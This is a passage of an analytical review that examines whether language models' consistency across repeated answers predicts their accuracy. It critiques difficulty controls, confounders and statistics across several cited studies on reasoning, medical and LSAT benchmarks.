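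In Bao and colleagues' results, the correlation between consistency and difficulty, $r_{cd}$, is about −0.55. If we assume that difficulty for other models correlates at −0.5 with a model's own correctness, difficulty alone would produce a correlation of about 0.28 between consistency and correctness. Controlling for difficulty would then reduce an observed correlation of 0.30, typical of Ding's results on GPQA, to 0.03. A correlation of 0.55, typical of the results for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, would fall to 0.38. These numbers mix different tests, models and measures of consistency, so they show only that difficulty could explain the weaker published correlations.

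### Comparing questions of similar difficulty

A more direct approach is to sort questions by difficulty and look for the gap within each group. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, did this for agents answering 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages. The agents could search for documents, open them, and submit an answer. Four models from 2024 and 2025 attempted each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total.

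Mehta defined consistency in an unusual way, by counting the different sequences of actions an agent took over its ten runs on a question. He called the question consistent if there were at most two sequences and inconsistent if there were at least four. This differs from majority share because two runs can reach the same answer through different actions, or different answers through the same actions.

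Mehta sorted questions into three bands by how often the four models' runs were right, with easy meaning at least 80% of the time, medium 40% to 79%, and hard less than 40%. The table shows accuracy on consistent questions minus accuracy on inconsistent ones, in percentage points, with the numbers of consistent and inconsistent questions in brackets. The last column is a new calculation that weights each band by its number of questions.

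| Model | All questions | Easy (132) | Medium (32) | Hard (36) | Average over the bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +45.3 | +16.5 (100, 23) | +34.3 (9, 21) | −4.2 (13, 22) | +16 |
| GPT-5 | +32.8 | +6.8 (106, 8) | +15.0 (16, 10) | +8.9 (19, 11) | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +26.1 | −0.5 (119, 9) | +6.4 (16, 11) | −5.8 (20, 12) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +17.6 | +11.2 (46, 58) | +6.7 (6, 22) | −5.6 (9, 24) | +7 |

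Sorting questions by difficulty removes more than half of the gap for every model and all of it for Claude. In the abstract, Mehta writes that the gap "survives controls for task difficulty". This is true of three models, but less than half of their original gap remains. Mehta does say in the body of the paper that difficulty is the main confounder.

On hard questions the gap reversed for three of the four models, which were less accurate when their answers were consistent. But each of the three answered very few hard questions consistently. Llama was consistent on nine, so getting one more of them right in every run would raise its accuracy there by 11 points and turn the gap positive. One more question would also be enough for Gemini, and almost enough for Claude.

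The scoring also marked some correct answers wrong. It accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, so "Pasek and Paul" was marked wrong because the reference was "Pasek & Paul". A single annotator judged that about 30% of the consistent errors on hard questions were mismatches of this kind. With a looser rule based on word overlap, the gap on hard questions became positive for all four models, at 9 to 16 points. Mehta concludes that the reversal was an artefact.

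That conclusion is probably right, but the new positive gap is no more reliable. The number of questions in each group didn't change, so Mehta seems to have rescored the answers without sorting the questions again. A question that every model answers with "Pasek and Paul" is easy, and it landed in the hard band only because the strict rule marked the right answer wrong. Under the looser rule, models are both consistent and right on that question. With a few such questions in the hard band, differences in difficulty alone would create a positive gap there.

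The model under study also supplies a quarter of the difficulty score. Suppose the other three models are right on a question 30% of the time. If the model under study is right in all ten runs, the average is 47.5% and the question counts as medium. If it is wrong in all ten, the average is 22.5% and the question counts as hard. A question can therefore leave the hard band because the model got it right consistently, which could help produce a reversal even without scoring errors.

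### Regressions that control for difficulty

Mehta also computed partial correlations between the number of action sequences and accuracy, controlling for difficulty as a continuous variable instead of dividing it into bands. A negative value means that more varied behaviour goes with lower accuracy. The correlations were −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5, −0.16 for Llama and 0.01 for Claude. With difficulty controlled for, the relation is still substantial for Gemini, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and essentially absent for Claude.

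Mehta attributes Claude's result to too little variation, since Claude was consistent and right on 68% of the questions. But GPT-5 was consistent and right on 62%, which isn't very different. With 200 questions, chance alone could produce a difference as large as the one between 0.01 and −0.16, so the two models may not differ.

Gemini's strong result also depends on the measure. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs gave the same one, Gemini's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%. The same rule raised the other three models' accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points. Gemini's action sequences predicted its errors well, but agreement between its answers did not, so its partial correlation provides little evidence about consistency in the usual sense of giving the same answer each time.

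The choice of control variable can change what a regression tests. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B write out its reasoning on 300 GSM8K problems. After each step, Zhao sampled five completions from that point and measured the entropy of their final answers. On some problems, the entropy never rose from one step to the next, meaning that the sampled answers never became less consistent. The model was right on 69% of these problems and 47% of the rest.

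Zhao then fitted a logistic regression to check whether difficulty explained the gap, using agreement among three separately sampled solutions as a stand-in for difficulty. With the other variables fixed, the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) were 2.37 times as high when entropy fell steadily. Each standard deviation increase in agreement multiplied the odds by 1.70.

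But agreement among samples is consistency, so the regression shows that one kind of stability predicts correctness in addition to another kind. It can't show whether either kind predicts correctness once difficulty is accounted for, because its only independent measures of difficulty are the lengths of the problem and the solution, which predicted almost nothing. Zhao lists the lack of a control for problem difficulty as a limitation. Sorting the problems by agreement barely changed the gap (21.5 points, against 21.9 before), but agreement is a coarse control because with three samples it can take only three values.

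Another reason to be careful with this regression is that the model scored 63% on the 300 problems but about 90% on the full set of 1,319. A random sample of 300 can't differ that much by chance, so something else, perhaps the answer-extraction software, must have lowered the scores in the run that the regression used.

Another kind of evidence also suggests that much of what predicts correctness is a property of the question. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), two large open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, learned to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. When they saw the questions but not the answers, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness, and about equally good at predicting Llama's. If each model had special information about its own weak points, it should have predicted its own correctness better than the other model did.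 This evidence is indirect because it comes from trained predictions, while repeated sampling observes how the model actually answers.

### Choosing a measure of difficulty

All these controls depend on how difficulty is defined. Controlling for the model's own chance of answering a question correctly, which is the most tempting definition, removes the effect under study. With two options, this chance almost determines which answer wins the vote, so anyone who knew it would learn nothing more from consistency. The regression would find no effect, however useful consistency was to people who didn't know the chance.

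Bao and colleagues avoid this by leaving the model under study out of its own difficulty score. They note that including it could create a mechanical association, especially in comparisons restricted to right or wrong answers. Some of the problem remains because other models resemble the one under study, particularly those from the same family. The closer the resemblance, the more their errors serve as a proxy for the model's own.

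Models also share mistakes, as the GPQA results showed. A common misconception or a faulty answer key makes a question look very hard by the models' error rate, even if people find it easy. The models may all give the same wrong answer very consistently, which lowers or reverses the gap among "hard" questions. Eight reference models that share mistakes also provide less information than eight independent ones would.

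Difficulty can also be measured from human results. Bao and colleagues compared the models' error rates with the human-derived difficulty ratings that came with the problems. The correlation was 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC, so what is hard for humans only partly matches what is hard for the models.

Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024), in *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, used students' answers to 451 unpublished biopsychology exam questions. They gave four open models each question with its three options in all six possible orders and recorded how often the model's choice changed. This measure and one based on token probabilities correlated only weakly with how many students got a question wrong, and the pattern differed between questions the models got right and wrong. The best model answered 90% of the questions correctly, compared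 with 70% for the students. Measuring difficulty from students' answers avoids the problem of shared model errors, but controlling for it may therefore remove little of what makes a question hard for a model.

Controlling too weakly for difficulty is as misleading as controlling too strongly. Suppose someone labels the questions in the opening example as easy or hard but gets one label in five wrong, at random.

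| | Right if consistent | Right if inconsistent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 81% | 40% | 41 points |
| Labelled easy | 87% | 57% | 31 points |
| Labelled hard | 64% | 33% | 32 points |

Difficulty explains the whole gap, yet three quarters of it remains after controlling for difficulty, because the questions labelled easy still include some hard ones, on which the model is both inconsistent and wrong. A gap that remains after a rough control is therefore weak evidence that consistency adds anything beyond difficulty. This objection applies to the remaining gaps in Mehta's data, where three wide bands and four models define difficulty.

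Even eight models may be too few to measure difficulty reliably. Bao and colleagues split their reference group into two halves of four and compared the halves' difficulty rankings. The rankings agreed well on E2H-AMC, with a median correlation of 0.82 over all 35 possible splits. On HARP the median was only 0.46, so which HARP problems count as hard depends heavily on the choice of models.

### Different answers to the same question

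The strictest control is to compare one model's different answers to the same question. Difficulty is then constant within each comparison, so it can't explain the link, and no one has to measure it.

Judging single answers requires a score for each answer. Majority share describes a whole set of samples, so it has only one value per question and can't be used. Researchers have mostly used probabilities or other signs of certainty instead. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how such a score can look good without distinguishing between answers to the same question. A model answers two questions ten times each. On one question, nine answers are right and all ten have a certainty of 1. On the other, one answer is right and all ten have a certainty of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question.

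Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of certainty, all computed from token probabilities, on five open models. For all 20 combinations of model and measure, certainty was better at separating questions the model tended to get right from those it tended to get wrong than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, every measure was close to chance on this second task. Certainty near the start of a response already reflected the difficulty of the question, while the weaker signal about whether the answer was right came mostly near the end.

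Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had earlier found the same weakness in four other confidence scores. They took pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one had the higher score. Averaged over nine models and four tests, this happened 52% to 62% of the time, depending on the score. The best-calibrated method, in which the model rates its answer 0 or 1, was the worst at this comparison and the least helpful for weighting votes. A score can be well calibrated just by matching the difficulty of each question.

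Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, separated four levels of comparison. They studied sequence probability, the probability a model assigns to its whole response, found by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. This differs from consistency because a model can reach the same answer in every sample through different lines of reasoning, each of them improbable. The study used open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on six tests, with eight decoding methods (procedures for choosing tokens).

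| What they compared | What stayed the same | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding methods | Model and test | Methods that gave more probable responses were not reliably more accurate |
| Settings of one method | Model, test and method | Changing the setting could raise probability, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose |
| Questions in one test | Model, test, method and setting | More probable responses were usually right more often |
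| Responses to one prompt | All of these and the question | Correlations centred on zero |

Each row holds the model fixed, so none of these results is evidence about whether more consistent models are more accurate. The third row corresponds to the item-level claim. In that row, instruct models had mostly positive correlations, the strongest on MATH-500. Base models often had negative correlations on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The correlation tended to be higher where the model was more accurate.

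The correlations in the third row are easy to overestimate because they are between group averages, which usually correlate much more strongly than individual cases, as Robinson's census figures showed. Zenn and Geiping sorted the responses into ten groups by probability, so the near-perfect correlation they report for one model on MATH-500 is calculated from the averages of ten groups. Response length probably contributes to the correlations too. Each additional token multiplies a response's total probability by another number below one, so longer responses tend to be less probable, and models write longer responses to harder problems.

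The fourth row holds difficulty constant by comparing responses to the same prompt, and the relation largely disappears. Zenn and Geiping computed a correlation for each prompt, using 32 responses. The correlations were spread about evenly on both sides of zero, and the average was positive only on MATH-500. They were higher for prompts that the model usually answered correctly. In line with these findings, weighting each vote by its response's probability often gave worse results than counting all votes equally.

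For sequence probability, most of the link with correctness comes from differences between questions. We can't conclude the same about consistency, because a response's probability depends on its wording as well as its answer. Two responses with the same answer can have very different probabilities.

Majority voting provides a more direct test, because it selects the answer the model gives most consistently to each question. In Mehta's agent data, taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points over a single run. Declining to answer unless all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the models. Agreement was therefore much better at identifying which questions the model would get right than at finding the right answer to a given question. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, though, because voting must still answer every question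 and can help only where the runs disagree.

### Restarting the reasoning partway

The best evidence that question difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between consistency and accuracy comes from a study that measures a form of consistency for each answer separately. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) let a model finish its reasoning, cut the reasoning off after 75% of its tokens, and had the model write the rest again to see whether it reached the same answer. They tested five open reasoning models on three maths competitions and a science test, FrontierScience-Olympiad.

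The comparison uses only problems where the model's samples included both right and wrong answers, so that each problem contributes to both rates. Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and test, by 7 to 60 percentage points. The table shows the smallest and largest gaps and three in between.

| Model | Test | Right answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced |
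|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron3-30B | Brumo 2025 | 75.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | HMMT February 2026 | 78.3% | 29.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Nemotron2-9B | FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% |

Reproduction had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.80 for identifying which of two answers to the same problem was right. It beat five other scores, including two based on the model's stated confidence, in 15 of the 20 combinations. Scores based on token probabilities often had an AUROC near 0.5, which agrees with Zenn and Geiping's results, and for one model they fell below 0.5.

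Difficulty can't produce these gaps, but popularity might. Suppose the first 75% of the reasoning fixes the answer with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise the model in effect starts afresh and gives answer $a$ with its usual frequency $p_a$. Then

$$\text{reproduction rate of } a=\lambda+(1-\lambda)\,p_a .$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, a right answer that the model gives 60% of the time would come back 80% of the time, and a wrong answer that it gives 10% of the time would come back 55% of the time. This 25-point gap would appear even though right and wrong reasoning are equally stable. Reproduction would then only show which answer was more common, which a simple vote already shows.

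Iwase and colleagues partly address this question. The gap between right and wrong answers persisted on problems where the model was right less than half the time. Popularity could still play a part in these cases, because a right answer can be the most common one with far less than half the votes when the wrong answers are scattered. On easier problems, right answers came back more often, while the rate for wrong answers changed little.

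The voting results are better evidence. In some cases, giving more weight to reproduced answers changed which answer won. If reproducibility reflected only an answer's popularity, the weighting would strengthen whichever answer was already ahead, and with enough samples the winner would be the same as in a plain vote. With Ministral3-14B, plain voting levelled off at 57.6% on AIME 2025, and weighted voting reached 61.6%. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, the figures were 14.2% and 17.3%. Right reasoning must therefore have been more stable than wrong reasoning in ways that the vote counts didn't capture. The gains are small. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so four points is about one problem. Nemotron3-30B gained nothing on AIME, where plain voting already reached 96.7%.

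A same-question comparison needs at least one right and one wrong answer to the same question, so even a strong result has limited reach. When a model makes a self-consistent error, there is no right answer to compare it with. The comparison therefore leaves out the cases in which someone who trusts a consistent answer would be wrong.

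## Studies that estimate both levels from the same data

Testing several models on the same items lets researchers estimate how consistency relates to accuracy both across models and within each one. If the two relations differ, the reason can't be that one study used harder questions or different prompts than another. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) did this with medical concepts in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. Models that were more consistent overall repeated more medical mistakes, but within a single model, consistency on a concept barely predicted how many mistakes the model made on it.

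### Whether a model agrees with its own output

Mancoridis and Hitzig measure consistency by having a model write something that should have a certain property and then, in a new prompt, judge whether it does. They don't use repeated sampling or rewording. In one test, the model changes a multiple-choice question so that none of the options is right, adds "None of the above", and answers the changed question. Picking any other option counts as inconsistent. In another, the model writes an example of a concept and then judges whether it is valid.

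There are twelve such tests. Because guessing would pass some more often than others, Mancoridis and Hitzig correct each score for chance and then average the results. Their correction uses the same kind of formula that Goel and colleagues apply to pairs of models. A score of 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. This score measures a different property from majority share, the proportion of repeated runs that give the most common verdict. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five times each, the majority share averaged 92%. It was still 88% for tests where the model usually contradicted itself, so a model can contradict itself consistently from run to run.

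Mancoridis and Hitzig drew their outcome from a catalogue of mistakes confirmed by physicians, each tied to a short patient scenario. For each model and each of 49 concepts, such as bleeding risk or seizure management, they calculated the share of the relevant mistakes that the model repeated. They also measured the model's accuracy on MedQA exam questions about the concept.

The consistency tests covered ten models, but Gemini 3 Pro was dropped from the medical analysis when Google discontinued the version in use. The regression has 440 model-concept pairs, which fits nine models rather than ten (9 models × 49 concepts = 441).

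### What each coefficient compares

For model $m$ and concept $c$, let $Y_{mc}$ be the share of mistakes repeated, $A_{mc}$ the exam accuracy and $C_{mc}$ the consistency. The regression is

$$\operatorname{logit}E[Y_{mc}]=\beta_0+\beta_1A_{mc}+\beta_2C_{mc},$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive $\beta_2$ means that higher consistency goes with more repeated mistakes. Pairs with more mistakes behind them get more weight.

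| Regression | Coefficient on consistency | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, errors clustered by concept | 1.116 | 0.224 | below 0.000001 |
| All pairs, errors clustered by concept and model | 1.116 | 0.533 | 0.036 |
| With model fixed effects | 0.147 | 0.334 | 0.66 |

The pooled coefficient of 1.116 compares pairs with the same exam accuracy, whether or not they involve the same model, so it mixes differences between models with differences between concepts. Model fixed effects replace $\beta_0$ with a separate intercept for each model, so the regression compares, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 on seizures only with Claude Opus 4.5 on other concepts. This cuts the coefficient by 87%, which suggests that most of the pooled association comes from differences between models.

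The nine models repeated about 70% of the mistakes on average. Raising consistency by one standard deviation (0.21) would increase that rate to about 75% according to the pooled coefficient, and to just under 71% according to the fixed-effects coefficient.

The first p-value for the pooled coefficient is too low because it ignores the dependence among rows from the same model. Each model supplies about 49 rows, and a model that is error-prone in general will do badly on many concepts. Clustering by model as well as concept accounts for this and more than doubles the standard error. The resulting p-value of 0.036 is probably still too low, because it uses a normal approximation, which is reliable only with many clusters. With only nine models, the usual correction (a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom) gives about 0.07.

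The 95% interval for the fixed-effects coefficient runs from about −0.51 to 0.80. Compared with the 70% rate, a concept on which a model is one standard deviation more consistent could have a mistake rate anywhere from 68% to 73%. If the item-level claim is right, the coefficient should be negative, so the data are compatible with a modest effect for or against the claim. The interval overlaps with the one for the pooled coefficient (0.07 to 2.16), so the study doesn't firmly establish that the two relations differ.

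Noise in the consistency scores further weakens the fixed-effects result. The published spreads suggest that each pair had only one scored run of each test. If a pair's twelve results were unrelated, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, only slightly below the observed 0.21. A pair's score therefore mostly reflects the quirks of individual tests and very little that the tests have in common.

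Random error in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero. Averaging over 49 concepts removes most of the error from a model's overall score, but the fixed-effects regression relies on the noisy differences between concepts. The true relation within a model, whether positive or negative, could therefore be several times stronger than the estimate.

### Reasons to doubt the link between models

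The pooled result depends heavily on one of the twelve tests, in which the model gives a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then judges whether the reasoning is incomplete. Without this test, the coefficient falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Removing any one of three other tests also raises the p-value above 0.05, but changes the coefficient much less.

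A model can fail the incomplete-reasoning test by overlooking the gap in its reasoning, or by writing complete reasoning despite the instruction and then correctly judging it complete. A model that tends to explain everything would therefore look inconsistent. It would probably also omit fewer safety warnings, and many of the medical mistakes are such omissions. So consistency on this test may be related to medical mistakes partly because the test measures how thorough a model is.

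A tendency to answer yes could have a similar effect. Ten of the tests end in a yes-or-no judgement, and "yes" is the consistent answer in each. A model that always answered yes would score 1 on those tests. Even at chance level on the other two, it would average 0.83, well above the actual mean of 0.66.

Such a model might also agree too readily with patients. In one scenario, a patient with heart disease and chest tightness asks whether the problem is really anxiety. The model replies that the symptoms are "very consistent with anxiety" and only then mentions when to seek emergency care. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated agreeableness from consistency. Rewriting half the tests so that "no" was the consistent answer would help separate the two. The negative correlation that Lunardi and colleagues found among small models probably also came from a habit of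 always choosing the same option, regardless of the question.

The mistake catalogue causes a different problem because it isn't a neutral sample of medical errors. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, built it from conversations between a language model playing a patient and another playing a doctor. The models included versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and Grok. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted 7,010 mistakes and wrote a scenario to provoke each one.

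Proniakin and colleagues kept a scenario only if Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 repeated the mistake, which left 3,390 scenarios. If both models handled a scenario correctly, the software could write a harder version and test them again. Physicians then reviewed a sample and confirmed 211 distinct mistakes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the two models that decided which scenarios stayed in the catalogue, are also in the regression. Gemini later handled only 20% of the confirmed scenarios correctly, and Proniakin and colleagues suggest that this selection may be why. Gemini also scored well above average on at least three of the consistency tests, so the selection could have strengthened the link between consistency and mistakes. The selection did less harm to GPT-5, which handled 44% of the scenarios correctly, the second-best result among the twelve models tested.

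For the same reason, the outcome doesn't measure overall accuracy. A model could avoid most of the catalogued mistakes and still make many others that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-5 would make. Exam accuracy, the only measure of general medical knowledge in the regression, was associated with fewer repeated mistakes. But it averaged 90%, which leaves little room for differences between models.

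General capability could therefore still explain part of the result. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was almost perfectly consistent on several tests but handled only 15% of the scenarios correctly, while the much newer GPT-5.2 handled 53%. With nine models, one or two like GPT-4o can produce much of a correlation. The study is a good reason not to assume that more consistent models are safer, but it is weak evidence that they are generally worse.

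### Larger models repeat more of the errors they make

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used consistency in the narrower sense of giving the same answer in repeated samples. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched it in meaning.

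Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. These may not be the same self-consistent errors at each size, because a larger model could correct some of them and repeatedly give the same wrong answer to other questions where the smaller model's answers varied. Faulty answer keys, which make some right answers look like repeated errors, could also keep the number from falling.

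Detectors based on agreement must fail on these errors by construction. If every sample has the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero, the score that should mark the most trustworthy answers. A right answer can tie with the error but can't look safer. If a fraction $u$ of the right answers also have unanimous samples, then

$$\text{AUROC for self-consistent errors}=\frac{u}{2}\le 0.5 .$$

If 80% of the right answers are unanimous, for example, the AUROC is 0.4, which is worse than guessing.

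Tan and colleagues' results for semantic entropy on four models fit this closely. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Two of the eight figures for self-consistent errors were slightly above 0.5, probably because the detector used ten samples rather than 15, or grouped some of them differently.

Evidence from outside the samples worked better. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict errors from a model's internal activity. The probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for self-consistent errors when tested on the same kind of questions they were trained on. Adding a probe on a second model that had read the same answer raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.93.

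A second model can help because it often doesn't share the error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap might be larger between equally capable models, since the Llama model is five times the size and probably answered many of the questions correctly.

### The effect of size per 100 questions

The following invented figures show what happens when a larger model makes fewer inconsistent errors but just as many self-consistent ones.

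| Per 100 questions | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 50 | 80 |
| Consistent and wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Inconsistent and right | 10 | 5 |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 30 | 5 |
| **Right overall** | 60% | 85% |
| **Consistent overall** | 60% | 90% |
| **Right, if consistent** | 83% | 89% |
| **Consistent, if wrong** | 25% | 67% |

The large model is more consistent and more accurate, which fits the model-level claim. In both models, consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones, so the item-level claim also holds. Users can trust a consistent answer a little more if it comes from the large model.

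But consistency is a worse way of finding errors in the large model than in the small one. Two thirds of the large model's errors are consistent, compared with a quarter of the small model's. The item-level correlation between consistency and correctness is 0.58 for the small model and 0.33 for the large one, even though someone reading a single answer is better off with the large model.

Suppose a person checks every inconsistent answer and corrects the wrong ones. With the small model, they check 40 answers and find 30 errors. With the large model, they check 10 and find 5. In both cases, 10 errors per 100 questions remain, all in consistent answers. Using the large model reduces the checking by three quarters but doesn't make the final answers more accurate.

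### Harder questions can change the pattern

Tan and colleagues used short factual questions, and the pattern may not hold on harder ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split each model's error into bias, its tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter among its answers:

$$\text{share of error due to inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}} .$$

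A share of 0 means the model's errors are always the same, and 1 means they all come from scatter. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, using at least 30 samples per question. The samples differed both in their random choices and in the worked examples in the prompt, so this measure combines the effects of repetition and prompt changes. They sorted the questions by difficulty using the length of the largest model's reasoning.

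On easy questions, the inconsistent share of the error fell as the models got larger, which agrees with Tan and colleagues. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. The consistent share of errors, which rose from 25% to 67% in the example, therefore does not always rise with model size. On hard questions, a larger model's errors may be at least as inconsistent as a smaller model's.

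Hägele and colleagues also compared a model's answers to the same question. For each question in GPQA, they split the model's samples at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were noticeably less consistent with each other than those with shorter reasoning, but about as accurate on average.

### Near-perfect scores on a law school test

Measuring consistency can reveal few errors in models that rarely make mistakes. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, drawing five samples for each of 1,037 questions from older tests. The last two columns below are counts derived from the published percentages and from the questions on which the vote changed the result.

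| Model | All five samples agree | First answer right | Majority answer right | Wrong first answers | Corrected by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 28 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 91.7% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 30 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 25 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.9% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 30 | 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 92.8% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 29 | 14 |
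| QwQ-32B | 88.9% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 57 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 35.3% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 428 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 44.6% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 374 | 99 |

Over all eight models, the correlation between unanimity and majority accuracy is above 0.99, but nearly all of it comes from the gap between the two small models and the rest. Among the five best models, the correlation is −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Consistency would therefore be of almost no help in choosing among these five. DeepSeek-R1 was the most unanimous of them and had the lowest majority accuracy, much as the most consistent model in Ding's comparisons wasn't the most accurate.

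Ku calls the leading models' errors "deterministic" and says voting has little effect because the models usually choose the same wrong answer all five times. The counts don't support this well. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's 28 wrong first answers and 68 of the 142 made by the five best models. Accuracy rose by less than two percentage points because there were few wrong first answers to correct.

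GPT-5's figure may exaggerate how often its answers changed. Its first answers in this experiment were right 97.3% of the time, compared with 98.6% to 98.8% in Ku's other runs on the same questions with reasoning switched on. A technical fault, such as a failure to extract some answers, could explain the difference. Kimi K2 Thinking is a more reliable example, because its first answers were about as accurate as usual and voting still corrected 14 of its 29 errors.

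Ku's description may fit the most recent official test better. GPT-5 got two of its 77 questions wrong, and voting corrected neither, but two errors are too few to support a general conclusion.

Agreement between samples still helped predict whether a single answer was right. Kimi's first answer was wrong on at least 14 of the about 75 questions where its samples disagreed (19%), and on at most 15 of the about 962 where all five agreed (1.6%). Part of this gap is automatic, because samples that disagree can't all be right. A fairer test of the item-level claim would be how often the majority answer was wrong when the samples disagreed, but the published totals don't show this.

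## Experiments that make a model more consistent

Neither correlation shows how accuracy would change if a developer deliberately made a model more consistent. The simplest way to do that is to lower the sampling temperature, which makes repeated answers more alike without adding any knowledge.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model replies with a single token. At a temperature of 1, it gives the right answer with probability $p$. At temperature $T$, that probability becomes

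$$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}} .$$

The table compares two questions. In the first, the right answer starts at 0.4 and the wrong one at 0.6. In the second, these values are reversed.

| Temperature | Chance that two samples match | Right, starting from 0.4 | Right, starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 16% | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

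Switching from sampling to always taking the likelier answer lowers accuracy from 40% to 0% on the first question and raises it from 60% to 100% on the second. Consistency rises by the same amount on both.

On a test with 70 questions of the second kind and 30 of the first, accuracy would rise from 54% to 70%. With the numbers swapped, it would fall from 46% to 30%. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the most common answer to each question, so in this simple case it only moves the accuracy of single answers towards that of the majority vote.

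Models that reason before answering are less predictable, because greedy decoding can miss the majority answer, as it did on the question about Janet's eggs. That may be one reason changes to decoding settings affected accuracy so irregularly in Zenn and Geiping's tests.

### Teaching a model to prefer its majority answers

Training can make a model tend to give the majority answer on its first try. Prasad and colleagues did this on the two maths tests in 2024 with Llama 3 8B, which is weak by current standards.

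1. The model samples eight solutions to each training problem.
2. The software drops the problem unless at least half the solutions share a final answer.
3. It pairs a solution that ends in the most common answer with one that ends in the least common.
4. Training makes the first solution more likely and the second less likely. Pairs with a wider gap in votes count for more, so six votes against one gives a weight of 5/8.
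5. The trained model goes through the same steps again, with a stricter cutoff and extra problems that a language model wrote in the style of the originals.

The first round used about 5,300 problems for GSM8K and 1,800 for MATH, and the second about 6,500 and 3,700. The last column below gives the results of a similar two-round method that chose its pairs using the correct answers.

| Test and way of answering | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | Trained with correct answers |
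|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, single answer | 41.2% | 61.0% | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| GSM8K, vote of eight | 51.8% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| MATH, single answer | 14.5% | 17.4% | 19.7% | 20.3% |
| MATH, vote of eight | 18.2% | 25.7% | 24.6% | 26.9% |
| ZebraLogic, single answer | 11.6% | 17.0% | 18.1% | – |

The average majority share rose in every round on all three tests. In the second round, single answers became more accurate while the majority vote became slightly less accurate, as one would expect if training mostly moved single answers towards the majority. The first round did more than that, raising the accuracy of the vote on GSM8K by almost 20 points, so the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on many questions. Some of this gain probably came from learning to set out an answer properly, because the maths experiments started from a base model.

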